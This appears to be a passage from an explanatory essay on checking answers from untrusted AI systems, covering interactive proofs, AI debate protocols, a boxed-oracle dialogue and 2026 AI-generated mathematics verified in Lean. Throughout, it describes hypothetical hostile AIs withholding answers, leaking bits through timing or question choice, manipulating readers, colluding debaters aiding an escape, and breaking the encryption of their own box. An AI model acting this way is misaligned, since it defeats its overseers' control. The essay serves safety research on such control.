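Shamir's more general protocol is even more demanding. According to MIT, the prover's running time is at least 2^(S log S) for a computation that uses S units of memory. For S = 100, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, a computation with 100 bits of memory can go through only about 10³⁰ different states before it repeats.

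Later protocols, called doubly efficient, reduce this extra work. In the version by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation, so proving an answer is not much harder than computing it. The verifier does far less work if the computation can run mostly in parallel. However, if the only known way to find that the answer is no is to try all 2ⁿ strings, the prover still has to do at least that much work.

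A genie can sometimes avoid the search by finding a reason that rules out all the strings at once. For example, as noted earlier, no formal proof is shorter than its theorem. The filter should accept formal proofs that no solution exists, as well as interactive ones. But there may not be a short argument for every question whose answer is no.

An interactive proof addresses the question "Is there a proof?", not "Can you find one?" A genie that has searched hard and found nothing may be sure that it can't do better, but that doesn't prove that no solution exists. It could use a doubly efficient protocol to prove that its program ran for ten minutes and output no solution. However, a genie that was withholding a solution could prove the same thing. The owner must still decide what to do with an honest genie that can prove neither answer.

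### Two provers and a human judge

IP = PSPACE applies to questions that a program could settle by itself. An owner might also want to know whether a contract is fair or a scientific study is sound, which requires human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the theorem is no longer true when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person. The sum-check example suggests why, because its last step evaluates the formula at (3, 5), where the variables are neither true nor false. A person can judge a contract in which a clause is present or absent, but not one in which the clause has the value 3.

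Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, solves this problem by adding a second prover. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and a judge decides who wins. Suppose Alice claims that a million-step computation ends in a yes, and Bob denies it. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob chooses the half where he thinks the error is. After about 20 rounds of this, the judge has only one step to check. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way, even when some steps depend on human judgement.

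The honest debater might need exponentially many steps in the 2018 version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced this to roughly the work needed to do the task, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The main assumption is that Alice can write out her reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time.

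They also cover cases where human judges disagree. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and rejects a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She estimates that 3/4 of people would agree. If Bob challenges her, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it does depend on K, which measures how strongly small shifts in human opinion can change the final result. With the protocol's stated constants and K = 1, settling one challenge takes about 20 million judgements. The researchers also formalized a version in Lean with different constants, but they ran no experiments.

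Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that the judge can decide a debate about a computation made of s elementary logical operations by reading only log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion operations, the judge reads about 30 bits to find out which operation Bob is pointing to and three more to check it. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, and Alice has to write down a billion values, most of which the judge ignores. Even 33 bits give a hostile genie a much wider channel than Christiano's single bit, because Bob chooses which of a billion operations the human judge looks at.

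### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate also fails if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can tell which ones are false. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing it.

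*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob only assigns a probability to each. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular probability is wrong. An honest Bob wins on average, using computation comparable to Alice's.

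But some correct arguments lose too. Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. Many long proofs have this structure. The main results also cover only questions for which the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgement, so they don't remove the original difficulty with coNP. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by redefining stability.

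All these protocols rely on real competition between the debaters. Two genies that wanted the same AI to escape could agree that one of them should lose.

### One prover and a sample of human answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and ask when it can prove the result of a computation that relies on human judgement. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general, because if the result depends on every human answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

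They therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result. The prover first carries out the computation and records every question to a human with the answer it expects. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so the prover can't alter the record later, and proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are right. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks real people those questions.

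With ε = 1%, people answer 200 questions, even if the record contains a million. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Ten independent runs, with 2,000 questions in all, would reduce this to about two in a billion. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography, and a superintelligent genie might be able to. Other versions are secure against any prover but require more work from the verifier.

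Robustness is a demanding assumption. The 2023 paper on debate uses contracts as its main example because one misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. Changing one answer is then enough to change the result, so ε must be below 0.1%, and the verifier would have to sample more than 2,000 answers, more than twice the number of clauses. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust, but it would not help here. If 101 people judged each clause, changing 51 of the 101,000 answers would still be enough to change the result.

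A second protocol needs only one query, but it assumes that the black box is a polynomial of low degree, which the verifier can evaluate at random points as in the sum-check protocol. A database can be converted into this form, but no one knows how to convert human judgement. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open which real tasks are robust and whether the protocols would run efficiently in practice. Both protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, so they don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

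### Verifiers that learn what to ask

In all of these protocols, people design the verifier's questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) instead trains a weak neural network to question a stronger one. The paper proves that a valid proof system corresponds to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier first commits to a strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. The theorem requires the verifier to minimize its error on the hardest possible case, but the training in the paper's experiments mainly reduced its average error.

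One experiment used 10,000 random networks of about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether two networks were the same apart from their labels. It learned to do this almost perfectly when it could question a single prover over several rounds. Performance did not improve with debate, or when the prover could send only one message. The researchers attributed this mostly to the task, which has a simple solution that relies on asking questions.

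The other experiment tested whether a verifier could detect subtle bugs in Python programs. The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifiers were copies of GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained on its own. This is still far less reliable than the sum-check protocol, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training partly rewards the prover for misleading the verifier, a skill it might also use on people.

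## What the answers could be used for

The one-bit filter makes a hostile AI safer to question by discarding almost everything it writes. Even if every genie answered whenever it could, the owner would still need questions whose answers are worth the trouble. Yudkowsky doubted that such answers would do much to protect the world from dangerous AI. He argued this in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to go wrong.

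### The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle

Each time Bob names a danger, Alice adds a precaution.

| Alice's precaution | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | A mistake in its goals could make it want something else |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Its circuits give off radio waves that it might learn to control |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
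| Nobody tells it about humans | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It can send more through the timing |
| It answers at a fixed time, and only says which of two policies is better | It can coordinate with future AIs and steer people toward a hostile one |
| It sends proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a verifier, which shows 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | None: Bob agrees that this might actually work |

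Each restriction also makes the AI less useful. An AI that could act in the world might build nanotechnology and protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. An AI confined to the Moon can only give advice, and one limited to sending a few bits can only choose between policies that people have already written. Alice's last version, which Bob calls useless, reports whether a given theorem has a proof in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms commonly used as a foundation for mathematics.

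Alice protests that the oracle could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that it would put some fields decades ahead. But he thinks AI safety research at his own institute would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems, not proving them. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, such as the outline of an AI design with a proof about it, Bob replies that this would give it a rich output channel again and a chance to hide a trick in the design.

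Bob underrates what single bits can do, because the owner can use a series of them to recover a whole proof, circuit or program, as long as the filter can check it. A commenter made a similar objection to Fischer's IP-Oracle, saying that a yes about a nanotechnology design proves only that some design exists. Fischer answered that binary search extracts the design itself. The real restriction, for designs as much as for theorems, is that people must be able to write down exactly what they want.

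In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano called the solutions an owner could obtain "incredibly powerful". He wasn't sure they would be enough to produce a friendly AI, but strongly suspected they would make the task "astronomically easier, if used very carefully". He also thought the owner would not have to keep a dangerous AI boxed for long, because its answers would quickly lead to a more stable situation. He did not argue for these opinions in the post because he considered the subject too tricky. Bob's point about thinking up theorems directly challenges them.

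### Fischer's list of uses

For each possible use, Fischer asked in his 2022 proposal whether an oracle was capable of it and whether it would be pivotal, meaning that it would let a careful group prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security flaws, breaking encryption | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
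| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Finding better designs for AI systems | Probably | No |
| Finding AI systems that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

The uses in the first row would bring the oracle's owner a great deal of money and power. Fischer expected that investment in AI would rise if other people learned of these uses, which would make the situation more dangerous.

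Breaking encryption can be posed as a question with a checkable answer: "Find the secret key that matches this public key." If a genie can answer it for the kind of encryption used in Christiano's encrypted box, which holds the genie itself, the argument that the box is secure no longer holds.

For nanotechnology, Fischer reasoned that because chemistry follows mathematical laws, somebody might be able to specify a molecular machine mathematically. He said he wasn't qualified to judge how hard this would be, or how much of the design work it would leave for the AI. If writing the specification is most of the work, the oracle would not help much.

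The last row is a search for programs that do what a neural network does but have a simpler or more modular structure. A genie with no choice of answer could not plant a malicious program. But the program that scores best on some test may be unsafe even if nobody intended it, so people would have to understand the program they get. To ask for an understandable program, they would first need a formal definition of "understandable". Fischer named the lack of mathematical definitions as the main obstacle to all the uses relevant to AI safety. He offered the list to show that such an oracle would change the strategic situation, without claiming to know how to use one to prevent a disaster.

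### Aaronson's NP genie

Many important questions have no mathematical definition but have answers people could recognize. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a genie that answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it. Its answer must be in plain English and at most 1,000 characters long.

Aaronson would ask where to find the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where to point a radio telescope to get irrefutable evidence of extraterrestrial life, and which experiments possible with 2018 technology would reveal new physics. He would also ask for a sketch of a solution to the P versus NP problem. People would still have to search the seabed or run the experiment, but they would not have to trust the genie.

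Aaronson's readers found questions that such a genie couldn't settle. It couldn't predict next week's lottery numbers, because no evidence available today would confirm them. One reader doubted that anyone could verify that an unearthed chest was the Ark of the Covenant, another item on Aaronson's list. The genie couldn't settle some mathematical questions either. Aaronson pointed out that a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might take far too long to check.

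Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, another reader, thought the greater problem was that people are bad at checking. If they ask for a plan to stop climate change that they will expect to work, they will get one that sounds good to them but may not work. He suggested asking afterwards whether any argument would convince people that the plan was bad. Even so, he suspected that an adversarial oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

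Aaronson also considered the genie's failure to answer informative, since it would mean that no such evidence exists. That inference is reasonable if the genie knows where all the evidence is and wants to help. The genie's owner in Christiano's scenario can't draw it, because the genie may have missed the evidence or withheld it.

### What the checker leaves unchecked

A formal checker is much harder to fool than a person, but it confirms only that a solution meets the requirements as written. These may differ from what the writer meant, and this difference is called the specification gap.

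An owner who wants a program to sort a list of numbers might require a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The owner can also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but this still permits a program that takes a million years to sort a hundred numbers, or one that sends the list to a stranger first.

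The owner in this example would get the empty list even if every genie were honest. Christiano's slow method finds the shortest solution, and a program that exploits a loophole is often shorter than one that does the job.

Theorems have the same problem. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and adds a condition that no number can satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true, and the checker will accept a one-line proof that has no bearing on the conjecture. Even widely used problems contain such errors. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a revised version of a well-known set of competition problems that has "many fewer misformalizations" than the original. Its editors removed every statement they knew to be false and strengthened many others. They also put the original wording beside the formal statements to make mistakes easier to spot.

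### Gwern's objection

Fischer's random-subset method, which makes the AI choose from a random sample of acceptable outputs, is meant to exclude answers the AI has deliberately made dangerous. Gwern, commenting on the proposal, argued that this defends against the smaller part of the danger. An oracle can also cause a disaster by leaving something out, because most ways of carrying out an ambitious task are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them.

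The example of a plan for curing cancer that relies on an insecure database is also Gwern's. In his first version, the AI makes no hostile choice. The owner requests the plan dozens of times, reads each version closely, and inspects the AI's internal workings for thoughts of taking over the world, but finds nothing wrong. After strangers get in through the database and copy the AI, the owner demands an explanation. The AI replies that leaving the default password in place was a predictable mistake but did not interfere with curing cancer, so it had no reason to think about the password.

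Fischer agreed that omissions were a separate danger, but thought removing the deliberate kind of danger would be extremely useful. The owner would then have to defend against accidents and human hackers instead of a superintelligent enemy. In Gwern's example, it would be enough to keep the AI off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Fischer did not believe either of them would have made the mistake.

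Gwern answered that people would once have said the same about connecting language models to the internet, and then they connected them. He thought the owner does face a superintelligent adversary: "all of the incentives and factions of humanity". Fischer accepted this and said that his method did not solve global coordination, and might help only if people cooperated or the first group with such an AI had time to be careful.

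The two disagree mostly about how common bad answers are. Random selection protects the owner when dangerous solutions are rare. If 30% of the plans that pass the check have a serious security hole, a plan picked at random has a 30% chance of having one. To do better, the owner must think of the missing requirement and add it. Another commenter compared the situation to giving James Watt a nuclear power station without mentioning radioactivity. Watt could have checked that it produced steam, but he wouldn't have known to ask about radioactivity.

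### AI-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

Pure mathematics has fewer hidden requirements than cancer research. AI systems now do much of what Alice hoped for there, although nobody restricts them to one-bit answers. Formal checking was still rare in late 2025. *Formalization of Erdős problems* counted more than 1,100 problems on a website of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. People had solved about 40% of them, but only 17 of those solutions, roughly 4%, existed in Lean.

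In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a February post about its attempt at ten research-level problems, OpenAI said that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In August it announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten at about $2,000.

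On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

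Fewer than half of the main results came with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42%, based on the files, or around 156 results if each family has one main result. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about 50% lacked full verification.

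Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two others depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release and revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. A Lean version of the whole argument would have exposed this kind of mistake before publication.

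Three withdrawals out of 722 do not give an error rate, because nobody could have read more than a fraction of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, in some of the proofs. He is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof.

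### Who checks the statements?

Programs check Lean proofs, but people still have to decide whether the statements are right. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, reviewers read each new problem before it joins the test, and a program then verifies the solutions. In a copy of the rankings from September 2026, the leading system had solved 264 problems. The organizers prefer problems with published solutions, so reviewers usually have something to compare the formal statement with, but this is often not the case for new results.

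OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, shows how much can depend on a statement. A million-dollar Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning its particles cannot be arbitrarily light. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, which it described as part of the problem. A committee of physicists withheld the 1,147-page manuscript while examining it, and released the Lean code in November.

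*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post from that month, objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence", though it does not dispute the proof's logic. The official description of the prize problem specifically excludes weak existence unless further work shows that the object has the required properties. Ordinary mathematics has a simple parallel. Any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an endless sublist that settles toward some number, but we learn nothing else about the number from this fact alone.

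The physicists checked the statements. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, their assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly confirm that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. But a claim can match its Lean version and still not be what the prize asks for.

A mismatch between a paper and its code can also be fairly harmless. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper, still thinks the code contains a solution. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. A reader can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but may be studying the wrong argument when reading the paper to learn why.

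Checkers cannot determine whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found papers Bloom had missed.

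### Would theorem proving alone change little?

Bob claimed that a theorem prover would do little for AI safety, not that it would do little for mathematics. The many problems solved in geometry and number theory in 2026 are what he would have predicted, so they don't refute him. But theorems can matter outside mathematics. OpenAI has also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly even the best methods must solve certain hard problems. Hindustan Times notes that the hypothesis had implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If the disproof holds up, it removes a reason for thinking that much faster methods are impossible, though it may not provide a practical method.

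His other premise, that people must think up the theorems, now looks weaker. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because those questions were very specialized or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can do some of the work that Bob thought would remain for humans. But an untrusted AI that chooses the questions also has the rich output channel he warned about, since a 200-character statement can carry up to 1,600 bits.

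People also want a proof to do more than show whether a claim is true. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof of an Erdős conjecture by the company's model, published in May 2026, has already inspired further work by others, which a bare yes could hardly have done. The October manuscripts were much less helpful to some readers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

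Christiano's method would recover the proofs, but they would be harder to read than those a helpful author would choose. The faster version returns a nearly random choice among the shortest proofs that genies could find, whereas a helpful author would pick a clear one.
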